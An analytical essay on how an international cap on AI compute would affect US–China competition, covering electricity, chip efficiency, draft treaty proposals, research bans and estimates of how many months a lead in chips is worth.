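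300,000 kilowatts ÷ 200,000 chips = 1.5 kilowatts per chip

Under a cap of 100,000 such chips, a country would need 150 megawatts to run them. Running them all year would use 1.3 TWh, or 0.03% of America's annual electricity consumption and 0.01% of China's. If Rystad's forecast is right, the United States will add 150 megawatts of data-centre capacity every two days.

A cap per training run makes electricity even less important for training. If a treaty allowed runs of 10²⁶ FLOP, one run on H100s at 40% of their nominal speed would take about 69 million chip-hours and use about 0.1 TWh. The United States uses that much electricity in 13 minutes and China in about five.

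The two countries would also have no need to compete for power under a larger cap if it were no higher than the number of chips already running, because those chips already have power. If negotiators set the cap at three times the present stock, the countries would still compete for power until they reached the cap. Newer chips also draw more power each, so a treaty that counted chips regardless of speed would let demand for power rise gradually. But even at five times the power per chip, 100,000 chips would need only 750 megawatts.

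### Less efficient chips

China's own chips need more electricity than Nvidia's to do the same work. In April 2025 SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, compared two small clusters, Huawei's CloudMatrix 384 and Nvidia's GB200 NVL72. Huawei and Nvidia have both announced newer products since.

| | Huawei CloudMatrix 384 | Nvidia GB200 NVL72 |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | 384 | 72 |
| Speed (10¹⁵ FLOP per second) | 300 | 180 |
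| Power | 559 kilowatts | 145 kilowatts |
| Power per 10¹⁵ FLOP per second | 1.9 kilowatts | 0.8 kilowatts |

Huawei's system is faster because it contains over five times as many chips, but it uses 2.3 times as much power for each unit of speed. To reach a cap of 10²⁰ FLOP per second, Nvidia's systems would need about 81 megawatts and Huawei's about 186, excluding cooling. The extra 105 megawatts would be a negligible load on China's grid.

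Chinese local governments already subsidise electricity for data centres that use Chinese chips. The Financial Times reported in November 2025 that provinces such as Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were cutting these data centres' electricity bills by up to half, after technology companies complained that the chips were expensive to run. The subsidies brought the price down to about 5.6 US cents per kilowatt-hour, compared with an American industrial average of 9.1 cents. The Huawei systems in this example would cost about $91 million a year to power at the subsidised price, and the Nvidia systems about $65 million at the American average. Either bill is small compared with the $3 billion or more it costs to build an 81-megawatt AI data centre.

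Cheap power therefore helps China under a cap on speed or total operations, but only by making up for a weakness in its chips. It doesn't help under a cap on the number of chips. Each Nvidia chip in the comparison is about 3.2 times as fast as each Huawei chip, and China could not use its spare electricity to close that gap by running more chips than the treaty allowed.

### Unlimited inference

If a treaty caps only training, electricity helps determine how many people and companies can use AI. One gigawatt supports about 667,000 chips at 1.5 kilowatts each. If these are H100s reaching 20% of their nominal speed, and the model uses 100 billion parameters for each token, they could run about 6.7 million copies at once, each producing 100 tokens a second. A country with ten spare gigawatts could run 67 million copies.

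Demand for inference is likely to keep growing. Electricity use by AI-focused data centres rose 50% in 2025. The IEA says the energy used per AI task has recently fallen at least tenfold a year, but people are also turning to uses that need hundreds or thousands of times as much energy as a simple text answer. One such use is agents, AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks by themselves. Because agents can work unattended, human attention no longer limits how much inference people use.

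China has the spare electricity but lacks the chips. According to the IEA, analysts think the supply of fast memory limits the world to about 25 GW of new AI servers a year through 2027. China's average electricity consumption rose by 57 GW in 2025, so its grid could probably supply every AI server the world can make. But export controls keep China from getting most of them.

While the export controls last, a training-only cap would favour the United States, which has more chips and already runs more data centres. Every delay in connecting data centres to the grid would hurt American developers, and they would lose users in a long pause like the one in Texas. If China agreed to a cap in return for an end to the controls, the advantage could pass to China within a few years, since it could connect imported chips to its faster-growing grid.

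### A cap in megawatts

If a treaty limited the United States and China to one gigawatt each, Nvidia's systems would provide about 1.2 × 10²¹ FLOP per second and Huawei's 5.4 × 10²⁰. The United States would have 2.3 times as much compute, and China could not use its larger grid to close the gap.

The limit would also allow more compute each year as chips became more efficient. The IEA estimates that leading AI chips' performance per watt has risen by 30–40% a year over the past decade, though the gains are slowing. At those rates, the compute available under a fixed limit would double every two to two and a half years. Huawei's system would take between two and a half and just over three years to match Nvidia's 2025 system, and by then Nvidia's systems would have improved too. China could catch up only by improving its chips faster than Nvidia does, which is difficult without the most advanced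 manufacturing equipment.

Negotiators would have to decide whether the limit includes cooling. The best large data centres use 1.1 to 1.2 watts in total for every watt that reaches the computers, while older ones use 1.5 to 1.7. If the treaty measured power where it enters the building, an operator that went from 1.6 watts to 1.2 could run a third more chips under the same limit.

### Building for the end of a cap

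A government that expects a cap to fail or expire has reason to build spare power capacity early, because it is slow to build. A new chip factory takes about two years to bring into operation, compared with five for a gas turbine and up to ten for a grid connection. If the cap ended, a country with spare power could install new chips as fast as it could get them.

This favours China if the cap lasts long. China is building power stations for its factories and electric cars anyway, so it would not need a special programme that might alarm its rival. If its consumption grew 5% a year for ten years, diverting 2% of the resulting total to AI would free about 39 GW. In the United States, with growth of 2% a year, the same share would free about 12 GW. China would still need the chips, and chipmakers in both countries might have closed production lines during the cap.

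A short cap would probably favour the United States. About half of the data-centre capacity planned there for 2027 and 2028 is already under construction or has a roof, according to Rystad. If a cap on chips took effect next year, many of these buildings would stand partly empty, but their owners might keep the grid connections. Some would have little choice but to keep paying for them, because from January Virginia will require new customers to commit for 14 years and provide up to $1.5 million in collateral per megawatt. Owners who kept their connections could start installing chips as soon as the cap ended.

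China also has some influence over how fast the United States can add power capacity. According to ARI, in 2023 China processed 99% of the world's heavy rare earths, which are used in wind turbines and in magnets for data-centre cooling. The IEA says trade restrictions have already affected minerals used in data centres' power electronics. A cap on compute would not stop China from withholding these materials, although American companies could look for other suppliers while the cap lasts.

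## How draft agreements deal with the inputs they do not cap

Researchers and campaign groups have drafted agreements that would cap compute, and some of the drafts also deal with inputs the cap would not limit. These clauses show what the drafters expect rivals to do once chips are limited, since someone who believed that AI progress would stop once the chip supply stopped growing would have little reason to regulate research too. The drafts are weaker evidence of what governments expect, because many of the drafters want AI development to halt and would block even unlikely ways around a cap.

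Electricity plays only a small part in the draft agreements. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals, five of which would monitor power consumption to find hidden data centres. Four of the eight set thresholds, all in operations or speed rather than megawatts. These four are the draft treaty from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), the "Compute Pause Button" of Al Ramiah and colleagues, and two proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Two of the eight would track where AI researchers work, and Aaron Scher of MIRI co-wrote both.

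| Proposal | Ban on training runs above (FLOP) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP) | Ban on speeds above (FLOP per second) | Licence or monitoring above (FLOP per second) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft treaty | 10²⁴ | 10²² | none | 1.6 × 10¹⁶ (16 H100s) |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | 10²⁵ | none | none | none |
| Miotti and colleagues | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10¹⁹ | 10¹⁷ |
| Aguirre | 10²⁷ | 10²⁵ | 10²⁰ | 10¹⁸ |

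The limits on training runs range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ FLOP. The largest runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP, so the highest limit leaves some room for growth, while the lowest would force developers back to much smaller runs. Limits on a cluster's speed can also restrict the size of training runs. At 40% of its nominal speed, a cluster at Miotti and colleagues' maximum would need almost eight years to reach 10²⁷ FLOP, and one at Aguirre's maximum would need nine and a half months.

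### Banning the research

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis et al., 2025) sets out MIRI's draft treaty article by article. The United States and China would lead a coalition to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks). Developers could not train a model with more than 10²⁴ FLOP, and would need approval for anything above 10²². A separate limit of 10²³ FLOP covers further training of existing models, because 50 to 100 models had already passed 10²⁴ by mid-2025 and many are free to download. Any cluster of more than 16 H100s (about $500,000 worth of chips in 2025) would have to be in a monitored facility.

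The drafters added a research ban because they expect better algorithms to undo these limits. If efficiency keeps tripling every year, a model that takes 10²⁴ FLOP to train today will take about 1.2 × 10²² in four years. Sixteen H100s, a cluster too small to require monitoring, could then train it in nine days at the speed the drafters assume. One of the drafters, Barnett, found that eight H100s would have been enough for about half of the innovations he studied. The drafters also worry about sudden jumps such as the Transformer, whose gain they put at 7.2×, or about two years of normal progress. Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 352× would equal more than five years.

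Article VIII of the draft restricts four kinds of research:

- methods that would make general-purpose AI much more capable, or much cheaper to train;
- ways to train a model across many small sites, or to get around the limits on training;
- better manufacturing of AI chips;
- faster or more efficient designs for AI chips.

The draft agreement would restrict research on improving data, because it counts selecting and generating data among the methods of AI development. Research on particular applications, such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery, would remain legal. A technical body would divide restricted research into work that governments must monitor and work they must prohibit. Governments could not fund, host, teach or publish prohibited research. For training runs above 10²² FLOP, developers could use only techniques from an approved list, and American and Chinese inspectors at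 the site would both have to approve the run in writing.

The number of people covered depends on how far the ban extends. Scher and colleagues count about 5,000 technical staff at the top AI companies, perhaps a few hundred of them critical to frontier work. About 70,000 people attend the main AI conferences, around a million work for relevant hardware companies, and millions more have basic technical knowledge of AI. Governments would interview researchers, track their employment and place auditors in the riskiest organisations. Regularly interviewing 5,000 people seems manageable, but interviewing a million would be much harder, and Scher and colleagues suggest monitoring chip companies instead of their individual employees.

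*Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) examines whether governments could verify compliance with such a ban. It lists 28 possible mechanisms, including whistleblower rewards, search warrants, sting operations and software that reviews a laboratory's code. Scher expects whistleblowers and ordinary intelligence work to be the most effective against secret projects. Secret data centres are the hardest problem, because an experiment on eight H100s is practically undetectable. Inspectors could still limit the value of a secret discovery by checking the code of every large training run for unfamiliar methods. To use the discovery in a large run, the discoverer would then have to train on hidden chips too, which would need a much larger site.

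Scher is uncertain how well all this would work. He guesses that criminal penalties and social stigma would cut the effort going into frontier research to between 1% and 10% of its earlier level, but calls the figure speculative. Roughly, if growth in efficiency fell in proportion to effort, cutting effort to a tenth would reduce growth from threefold a year to about 12% a year, and a hundredfold gain would take 42 years instead of four. But researchers duplicate some of each other's work, so losing most of them may slow progress less than that. If growth fell only with the square root of effort, the hundredfold gain would take about 13 years. Even a ban that some researchers evaded would therefore delay progress by years, unless someone made a discovery as important as the Transformer.

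The drafters concede that their treaty gives up America's technological lead. The treaty would also expose American companies more, because they do more of the large training runs whose code and data inspectors would see. The United States would also find it harder to enforce a ban on publishing. The draft relies on the kind of secrecy law that the American government used in 1979, when it tried to stop a magazine from printing an article on the hydrogen bomb. The government dropped that case before the Supreme Court could decide whether such secrecy is constitutional.

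China would give up the chance to catch up with Nvidia and TSMC, because the draft bans better chip designs and manufacturing. China could also import chipmaking equipment only with American consent. In return, the draft presumes approval for sales of finished AI chips between members, so China could probably buy chips that export controls now block. American companies could keep running models they had trained before the treaty, and Chinese laboratories would not be allowed to match those models with new training runs of the same size. The United States would keep its lead in existing models for some time and would mainly lose the chance to extend it.

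### Lowering the cap as algorithms improve

A government that leaves research free can try to cancel its effects by lowering the cap. If efficiency grows g-fold a year, holding effective compute steady requires

cap after t years = initial cap ÷ gᵗ

If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, a cap of 10²⁵ FLOP would have to fall to 3.3 × 10²⁴ after one year and about 1.2 × 10²³ after four years to compensate. If efficiency grew tenfold every year, the cap would have to fall to 10²¹ after four years. *The Closing Window*, also by Barnett, classifies continued algorithmic progress as almost impossible to reverse and argues that restraining AI for more than a few months would probably require some limits on research.

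Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body could change the thresholds immediately in an emergency, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the United States and China both agreed to keep it. Either country could restore the older, higher limit by refusing. The draft probably had to allow this, since neither country is likely to let an international official lower its limits permanently. But a country benefiting from better algorithms under a fixed cap would have good reason to refuse.

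Al Ramiah and colleagues propose lowering the threshold when a model matches earlier performance with less compute. This works for published models, but a laboratory with a secret improvement could avoid triggering a cut by keeping its best model private. If a rival published such a model, the cut would apply to both. MIRI's technical body could detect more of these improvements, because it could ask for copies of every model trained with more than 10²² FLOP and test them. It would still miss anything trained on hidden chips.

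Lowering the cap can also be unfair to the side with slower progress. Suppose American laboratories triple their efficiency in a year, Chinese ones only double theirs, and the technical body cuts the cap to a third. The Americans can still train models as good as before, but China's effective compute per run falls by a third. The ratio between the two is the same as under a fixed cap, but China must accept weaker new models because of a discovery it doesn't have. Negotiators could base the cut on China's efficiency instead, but then the strongest American models would continue to improve, which the cap is meant to prevent.

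The cap is harder to adjust when an algorithmic advance's benefit depends on the scale of the training run. A method that triples efficiency at 10²⁵ FLOP may only double it in smaller runs. If the cap were then cut to a third of its previous level, even the laboratory that discovered the method would be worse off than before. An expert panel would need expensive experiments at several scales to set the right limit, and the two governments could argue over each result.

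A lower cap is also harder to enforce. The next table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings on hidden data centres with how long a cluster of each size would take to complete a banned training run, assuming its H100s run at 40% of their nominal speed.

| Hidden cluster (H100s) | How easy it is to find | Time to reach 10²⁴ FLOP | Time to reach 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | Difficult to conceal | 7 hours | 29 days |
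| 10,000 | Visible to satellites, unless the owner hides it | 3 days | 9.5 months |
| 1,000 | Cooling looks like that of a hospital or hotel | 29 days | 8 years |
| 100 | Fits into a 12-metre container | 9.5 months | 79 years |

At a cap of 10²⁶ FLOP, inspectors mainly have to find sites with 10,000 chips or more, which they can do fairly well with satellite images. At 10²⁴ FLOP, they have to find sites with a few hundred. The figure of 10,000 comes from a single study of public images, so intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller sites, but a determined government might be able to hide larger ones.

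Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million advanced AI chips to the companies that owned them. It attributed 1.12 million of the rest to China without identifying the owners, and Koopmanschap and Barten think that around a million chips would remain unaccounted for after a closer search. These figures give American officials a reason to resist a low cap, since they would have to trust that no untraced Chinese chips were training a banned model. Chinese officials could reply that the United States has far more chips and could more easily spare some for a secret site.

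### Publishing the research

*AI 2040*, a July 2026 scenario from the AI Futures Project, recommends a different approach called Plan A, in which the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. They let compute grow under supervision and try to slow algorithmic progress, so that most AI progress comes from larger training runs. Plan A is almost the reverse of a compute cap, but its method for slowing algorithmic progress could also be used with a cap.

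The deal would make all AI research public, which would also change how much a discovery is worth. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox, Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario, listed openness as the deal's second principle, after buying time. *total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post that welcomes the plan, describes openness as the main mechanism for deciding what to regulate, because each side can see what the other's researchers are doing.

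If an American laboratory with twice a Chinese rival's compute doubles its efficiency and keeps the method secret, its lead in effective compute grows to 4 to 1. If it has to publish the method, the lead stays at 2 to 1, although only the American laboratory paid for the research. A publication requirement would also stop a Chinese laboratory from closing the gap with its own discovery, so neither side would have much reason to race for better algorithms.

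Critics of the plan reply that a laboratory still gains from being first. It can use its discovery while others are reading the paper, and if efficiency triples every year, a one-month head start is worth about 10% more compute. Publishing may even attract researchers, who like to get credit for their work. A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement reports that another author found this argument compelling and agreed that any slowdown in algorithmic progress has to come mainly from regulation rather than openness.

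The most obvious objection to openness is that it gives the leader's methods to the follower. American laboratories would probably give up more than Chinese ones, because they now publish less. In exchange, the United States would learn far more about Chinese laboratories' work. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, American inspectors could audit at least 98.5% of China's chips, and China would have similar access to American ones. The United States would also keep its larger supply of chips, so losing its secrets would not by itself end its lead. China would give up its best chance of overtaking a rival with more chips, which is to find better algorithms and keep them secret.

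Openness also does not stop small laboratories. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement fears that someone will publish an algorithm so efficient that dangerous AI can run on modest hardware, and wants governments to restrict AI research to people with security clearances. Another replies that about 90% of algorithmic progress depends on scale, which is close to Gundlach and colleagues' estimate of 88%. That makes small laboratories somewhat less worrying, but these figures describe past advances and can't rule out a new one that works in small models. Kokotajlo objects to secrecy because it would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI systems are safe. He said he was open to the stricter version if there were enough political support and a way to limit the harm.

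Governments might also fail to act on what they saw. A sceptical commenter imagines an Indian company publishing a vague paper about a method that turns out to make its models more capable. The understaffed American regulator takes months to respond, and by then everyone has copied the method. The commenter doubts that this kind of regulation could slow progress more than twofold, and thinks it would give an advantage to firms willing to bend the rules. He trusts controls on chips and factories more, and would dismantle the chip industry altogether. The plan's defenders reply that 100,000 hidden chips would matter much more if nobody else had any.

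*AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critical essay, criticizes the plan for having no procedure for settling disputes. In the scenario, a Chinese company makes progress in 2031 on AI that keeps learning while people use it. American regulators want to ban the method, while Chinese regulators think it is safe. The two presidents bargain and threaten each other until Xi Jinping agrees to a ban on both sides. The essay questions whether a government would put its economy at a rival's mercy on such terms. One of the scenario's authors answers that this is still better than the present situation, and that he would welcome a better procedure. MIRI's vetoes are clearer, but they only determine which rule applies during a disagreement and don't resolve it either.

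The essay also argues that China may not want a deal, because China leads in many other industries and may not believe that an eight-month lag in AI is dangerous. Its reply is that the United States would have more reason to want a deal if China caught up. This is plausible, but it means the two countries would be most interested in a deal at different times.

One variant, which a commenter calls "Plan A*", would drop the attempt to stop algorithmic progress and rely on severely limiting the chip supply. He thinks this could provide an extra 15 to 30 years in many cases. For that to happen, algorithmic progress would have to slow a great deal when chips are scarce. If efficiency kept tripling every year for 15 years, the effective compute of a fixed stock of chips would grow 14-million-fold. At 1.7-fold a year, the rate estimated earlier for laboratories with a fixed number of chips, it would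 grow about 2,900-fold, which is still more than the ratio between the highest and lowest limits in the four proposals.

### Limiting the use of AI in AI research

A government could leave human researchers alone and restrict the AI systems that help them. In Plan A, publicly available models are supposed to be bad at AI research. Scher describes several ways to enforce such a rule. Developers could limit computer code to 5% of a model's training data and show that the model scores poorly on tests of AI research. Monitored chips could run only models on an approved list, or software could scan users' requests and flag work on new training methods.

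All of these measures have weaknesses. A test can show that a model can do research, but nobody can yet prove that a model can't. Users can disguise their requests, and a list of approved models works only on chips that inspectors know about. *The Closing Window* adds that a model may need 10,000 to 100,000 chips for training but only a few to run. Once a model good enough to do AI research exists, a small hidden cluster could run it. The drafters at MIRI set their training limit low in the hope that nobody trains such a model in the first place. A low limit becomes less useful as existing models improve.

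The United States would give up more than China under these rules, because American laboratories have more chips on which to run AI systems that do research. It would lose less if AI systems still do little of the research when the rules begin, so a government that expects to accept such rules eventually would do better to accept them early. American companies have the opposite incentive, because each improvement in their models increases what they would lose under the rules.

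Two American proposals from 2026 are closer to this approach than to a compute cap. The AI Futures Project set out options for domestic policy in August, and Dario Amodei proposed a waiting period in November. A domestic rule needs no treaty and no Chinese inspectors, but it gives American companies no assurance that Chinese ones will slow down too. MIRI's drafters estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. ChinaTalk's thought experiment about delayed releases suggests a more hopeful answer, but only while Chinese laboratories trail American ones. A Chinese laboratory that had caught up could use its own AI researchers to take the lead during the delay.

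## Who expects to win under a cap: stated views and a calculation

American and Chinese leaders often talk about who is ahead in AI, but hardly ever about who would be ahead under a compute cap. Most of their statements are about export controls or whether the United States should slow down on its own. These statements still show what each side considers its strengths, and a simple calculation can estimate how much those strengths would matter under different caps.

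### What the two governments say

President Trump opposes any slowdown. *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026) reports that he said in September that the United States was ahead and that "whoever wins AI wins". Mint's *AI development pace debate grows* reports that he also dismissed warnings about AI as a "hoax" and told Nvidia's chief executive that the critics might be helping China. 80,000 Hours quotes David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, as arguing that the United States was "only six to nine months ahead", so "every month counts". An official who agreed with both men would think a cap gave up months of lead for almost no benefit.

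Dario Amodei, who takes the dangers seriously, proposes in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that companies in democracies slow down together, and that their governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He thinks the United States could do this without losing its lead. NDTV's *Trump Has Few Good Options To Slow China's Rise As AI Superpower* quotes his call for a lead "as large as possible" and notes that he and Trump agree on the need to stop China from catching up.

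Guo Jiakun, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesperson, responded on 14 September that fear-mongering and confrontation would only hamper the governance of AI, according to Xinhua's *Fear-mongering will only hamper efforts toward sound global AI governance* (2026). In June his colleague Mao Ning had called for an "equal-footed, just, and non-discriminatory environment" for AI development, according to Global Times' *AI should not be owned by major countries* (2026). Neither mentioned a limit on compute, but the Chinese government could hardly describe a treaty as equal-footed if it allowed China a sixteenth of America's chips.

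An editorial in China's state-run Global Times, quoted by Mint, was blunter. It accused Amodei of trying to curb China's AI and uphold Washington's "monopolistic hegemony" in advanced technology. *US Tug-Of-War to Slow AI Designed to Contain China* (2026), from the Russian state news agency Sputnik, relays Chinese experts' view that Americans on both sides of the debate over slowing AI are trying to contain China. These statements are better evidence of how Beijing would publicly attack an unequal cap than of what it privately expects. China's cyberspace regulator has warned that AI might move beyond human control, so hostility to American proposals doesn't mean that Beijing sees no danger.

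### Chips as the main American advantage

Anthropic's *2028* (2026) contains the best argument that a cap would hurt the United States, although it is about export controls and doesn't discuss a mutual limit. Anthropic attributes most past gains in AI to more compute. It also thinks compute produces better algorithms, because a laboratory with more chips can run more experiments. It calls algorithmic improvements "both a function and a multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it". As AI systems do more of the research, the laboratory with more chips should pull further ahead.

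Anthropic acknowledges that China has world-class researchers, cheap energy and plenty of data. It says that without the export controls, China would have had everything it needed to match or surpass American AI. Equal caps on compute would put China in roughly that position.

If a treaty instead froze each country's present stock of chips, the same argument would favor the United States. It would keep its larger stock and, if compute produces algorithms, would keep finding more of them too. Anthropic also overstates the evidence when it says algorithms can't substitute for compute, since one of Whitfill and Wu's estimates implies that researchers can replace chips fairly easily.

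The United States might lead even under equal caps because of its other strengths. ARI suggests the concentration of elite researchers may explain why Western labs produced AlphaGo (DeepMind's Go-playing program), the Transformer and the first reasoning models. Astral Codex Ten finds no strong evidence in DeepSeek's models or Moonshot's Kimi K2 that Chinese labs use compute more efficiently than American ones.

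American companies also have far more money, with China's six leading AI companies together earning about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic do, according to 80,000 Hours. Even if nobody may buy more chips, a richer laboratory can still outbid its rivals for researchers and training tasks. This advantage would last longest under a cap on training runs, because a tight cap on the total stock of chips would also limit how many paying users a laboratory could serve.

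### What China could gain, and what it could lose

ARI argues that China may have the advantage in energy, data and talent, and that an AI system is "only as strong as [its] weakest input". If the second claim is literally true, the elasticity of substitution between inputs is zero. Under a tight cap, compute would be the weakest input in both countries, and extra electricity, data or engineers would add nothing. The strengths ARI lists would therefore help China under such a cap only to the extent that other inputs can substitute for compute, which the weakest-input claim rules out.

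China has a better chance in applications, meaning the use of finished models in factories, robots and weapons. According to Astral Codex Ten, China accepts being one or two years behind in models and hopes to win by putting them to use faster. A slightly older model that guides drones and runs assembly lines could be worth more to a government than a newer one that answers questions. Anthropic fears that China could make up for weaker models by adopting them more quickly.

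A cap on training would have little effect on the competition to apply AI. Jia Zijian, who founded a Chinese education technology firm, says in The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* that very few application developers train their own models, and that those who do don't need the best chips. A cap that slowed the development of frontier models would also give factories more time to adopt existing models before new ones replaced them, which would favour whichever country adopts them faster.

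Chinese AI executives, however, mostly complain about chips. Eddie Wu, Alibaba's chief executive, thinks the company's shortage of computing power could get worse over the next two years, and Tencent's president has said the company will train its models more slowly, according to Mint's *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard*. It also quotes a Shanghai investor who fears researchers will follow the computing power abroad. These executives have reason to lobby for more chips, but their complaints suggest they would welcome an equal cap, which would remove their largest disadvantage, and would dread a cap that made that disadvantage permanent.

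Under a freeze at today's ratio, China would lose the option of catching up in chips, which Rhodium Group thinks it could partly do by 2030 if Washington relaxed its controls. But China's choice of whether to accept a cap also depends on what it expects to happen without one, as Japan's did in 1922.

### When a rival's gain becomes a threat

Political scientists argued in the late 1980s and early 1990s about how much states care when a partner gains more than they do. Joseph Grieco, in *Anarchy and the Limits of Cooperation* (1988), described a state's satisfaction with an agreement as

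U = V − k × (W − V)

where V is the state's own gain, W is its partner's gain and k measures how much the state minds the gap. In the earlier example of a cap worth two points to the United States and six to China, U = 2 − 4k for the United States, which should sign only if k is below 0.5. Negotiators could also adjust the caps until each side gained four points. The value of k would then no longer matter.

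Duncan Snidal, in *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991), showed that worries about relative gains weaken as more states take part, because a state can offset its losses to some partners with gains from others. This offers little reassurance about AI, because two countries build nearly all frontier models.

Robert Powell's *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory* (1991) explained why a state would care whether its partner gains more than it does. In his model, states care only about their own gains, but a partner that gains more now may use its strength to attack them later. States can ignore the difference and cooperate when the losses from fighting would outweigh what an attacker could win, but cooperation breaks down when those losses are small enough.

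For AI, then, relative gains matter if the leader can use its advantage against the country behind it. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* describes a widespread belief in Washington that the first country to build human-level AI will win outright, and criticises that belief as dangerous. Anthropic makes the more limited claim that an army could field some new AI capabilities within weeks. A cap low enough to keep both countries from reaching such capabilities would reduce the fear of being behind, but that fear would return as algorithms improved unless negotiators kept lowering the cap.

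In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian reports asking people in Washington how far ahead the United States would need to be before it could slow down. None had a clear answer, and the policies they supported implied that a larger lead was always better. In Grieco's formula, this amounts to a k so high that the United States would reject any agreement that narrowed its lead.

Qian traces much of the anxiety to supposed Chinese advantages outside frontier models, and thinks people often mistake resources for useful capabilities. Her account suggests that the uncapped inputs shape American expectations, perhaps more than they should. But her account draws on conversations in one city, and those were about slowing down alone.

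Some analysts want the United States to have a bigger lead so that it can negotiate from strength. *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, by Fist, Khan and colleagues, recommends extending the lead to gain time for managing risks and more influence in international talks. A bigger lead could make China more eager for a deal, but only if American officials knew when to stop extending the lead and start negotiating.

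### How many months a lead in chips is worth

The earlier formula for China's lag, ln(ratio of compute) / ln(yearly growth in effective compute), also works under a cap. If physical compute grows fivefold a year and algorithmic efficiency threefold, effective compute grows 15-fold. The 16-fold American compute lead that the Institute for Progress estimates would then put China about a year behind, if both sides use equally good algorithms.

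Suppose a treaty freezes both stocks of compute at the same ratio and efficiency keeps tripling every year. China then needs ln 16 / ln 3, or about 2.5 years. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, it needs about 1.5 years. If the freeze also slows research, so that efficiency grows only 1.7-fold a year, it needs more than five years.

A freeze would also lengthen the lag that evaluators observe. When effective compute grows 15-fold a year, a seven-month lag corresponds to a 4.9-fold difference. Closing that gap through better algorithms alone would take 17 months if efficiency tripled every year. This assumes that Chinese laboratories keep copying as successfully as they do now.

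The ratio of effective compute is still 16 to 1 (or 4.9 to 1), so the longer lag doesn't put American models further ahead in quality. The lag grows because both countries take longer to improve. The ratio matters when two models compete on the same day, such as when one attacks a computer network that the other defends. A longer lag gives the leading country more time to prepare before its rival has the same capability. Anthropic reports that with early access to its Mythos Preview model, the makers of Firefox fixed more security bugs in a month than in all of 2025. With 2.5 years instead of one, American software companies could fix many more before a Chinese model was able to find them.

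For the same reason, giving up compute shortens a country's lead more under a freeze. If the United States gave up half its compute, it would lose about three months of its lead if compute were still growing, but almost eight months if compute were frozen and efficiency tripled every year. ChinaTalk argues that American laboratories could give up a large share of their compute and lose less ground than people expect. That argument is more convincing for a slowdown in which compute keeps growing than for a permanent cap.

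The next table also accounts for how fast ideas spread. It shows how many months China would trail under a cap if ideas spread immediately, if American methods reached China six months late, and if Chinese methods reached the United States six months late. A country that gets its rival's methods six months late falls six months further behind.

| US compute as a multiple of China's | Yearly growth in efficiency | Ideas spread at once | American ideas arrive late | Chinese ideas arrive late |
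|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 3-fold | 30 | 36 | 24 |
| 16 | 6-fold | 19 | 25 | 13 |
| 6 | 3-fold | 20 | 26 | 14 |
| 6 | 6-fold | 12 | 18 | 6 |
| 2 | 3-fold | 8 | 14 | 2 |
| 2 | 6-fold | 5 | 11 | China leads by 1 |
| 1 | any | 0 | 6 | China leads by 6 |

The calculation leaves out scale-dependent advances, which would add somewhat to the American lead at the higher ratios. It also assumes that efficiency grows equally fast in both countries.

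### When the agreed ratio decides

If the United States had 16 times as much compute as China, no plausible difference in algorithms would put China ahead. If algorithmic efficiency tripled every year, China would need a lead of two and a half years to make up the difference, and it would have to keep its methods secret for that long. But several laboratories copied OpenAI's first reasoning model within months. Faster research would not help much either. If China improved its efficiency 3.5-fold a year and the United States threefold, China would need 18 years to catch up, which is longer than the Washington naval limits lasted (less than 15 years).

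If two countries have equal compute caps, the one with better algorithms is ahead. If the caps are unequal, a country with less compute can still be ahead if it keeps its methods secret for long enough. Six months of secrecy would make up for a compute disadvantage of up to 1.7 to 1 if algorithmic efficiency triples every year, and up to 2.4 to 1 if it grows sixfold. As a compute ratio, the 5 to 3 battleship ratio that the United States and Japan agreed in 1922 would be just within the first limit.

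All four draft proposals with thresholds set the same limits for every country. Under an equal cap on training runs, the American lead in chips would no longer allow larger runs, so the quality of algorithms, researchers and data would decide who trained the best permitted model. The United States would still have more chips for experiments and inference, and could start much larger runs immediately if the agreement collapsed. In *How to pace the US frontier*, the AI Futures Project worries that chips left idle during an agreement would make AI progress dangerously fast afterwards, and proposes that each side be able to destroy the other's compute if the deal broke down.

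A freeze on total stocks would make it harder for China to compete through research, but how much harder depends on the weight of compute in research. Suppose the elasticity of substitution between chips and researchers is 1. If the two have equal weights, a country with a sixteenth of its rival's experimental compute needs 16 times as many researchers to match its research output. If compute has a weight of 0.20, as Douglas and Verstyuk assume, the country needs only twice as many. China might manage twice as many researchers as its rival but could never manage 16 times as many. The same treaty could therefore look hopeless or promising to Beijing depending on the weight of compute, which nobody has measured well.

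Negotiators would also have to agree on today's ratio. Published estimates range from 5:1 to 16:1. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead* estimates that rented clusters abroad supply a third of the compute that China can use to train its most advanced models. If the 16:1 estimate includes those clusters, leaving them out of a treaty would raise the ratio to 24:1.

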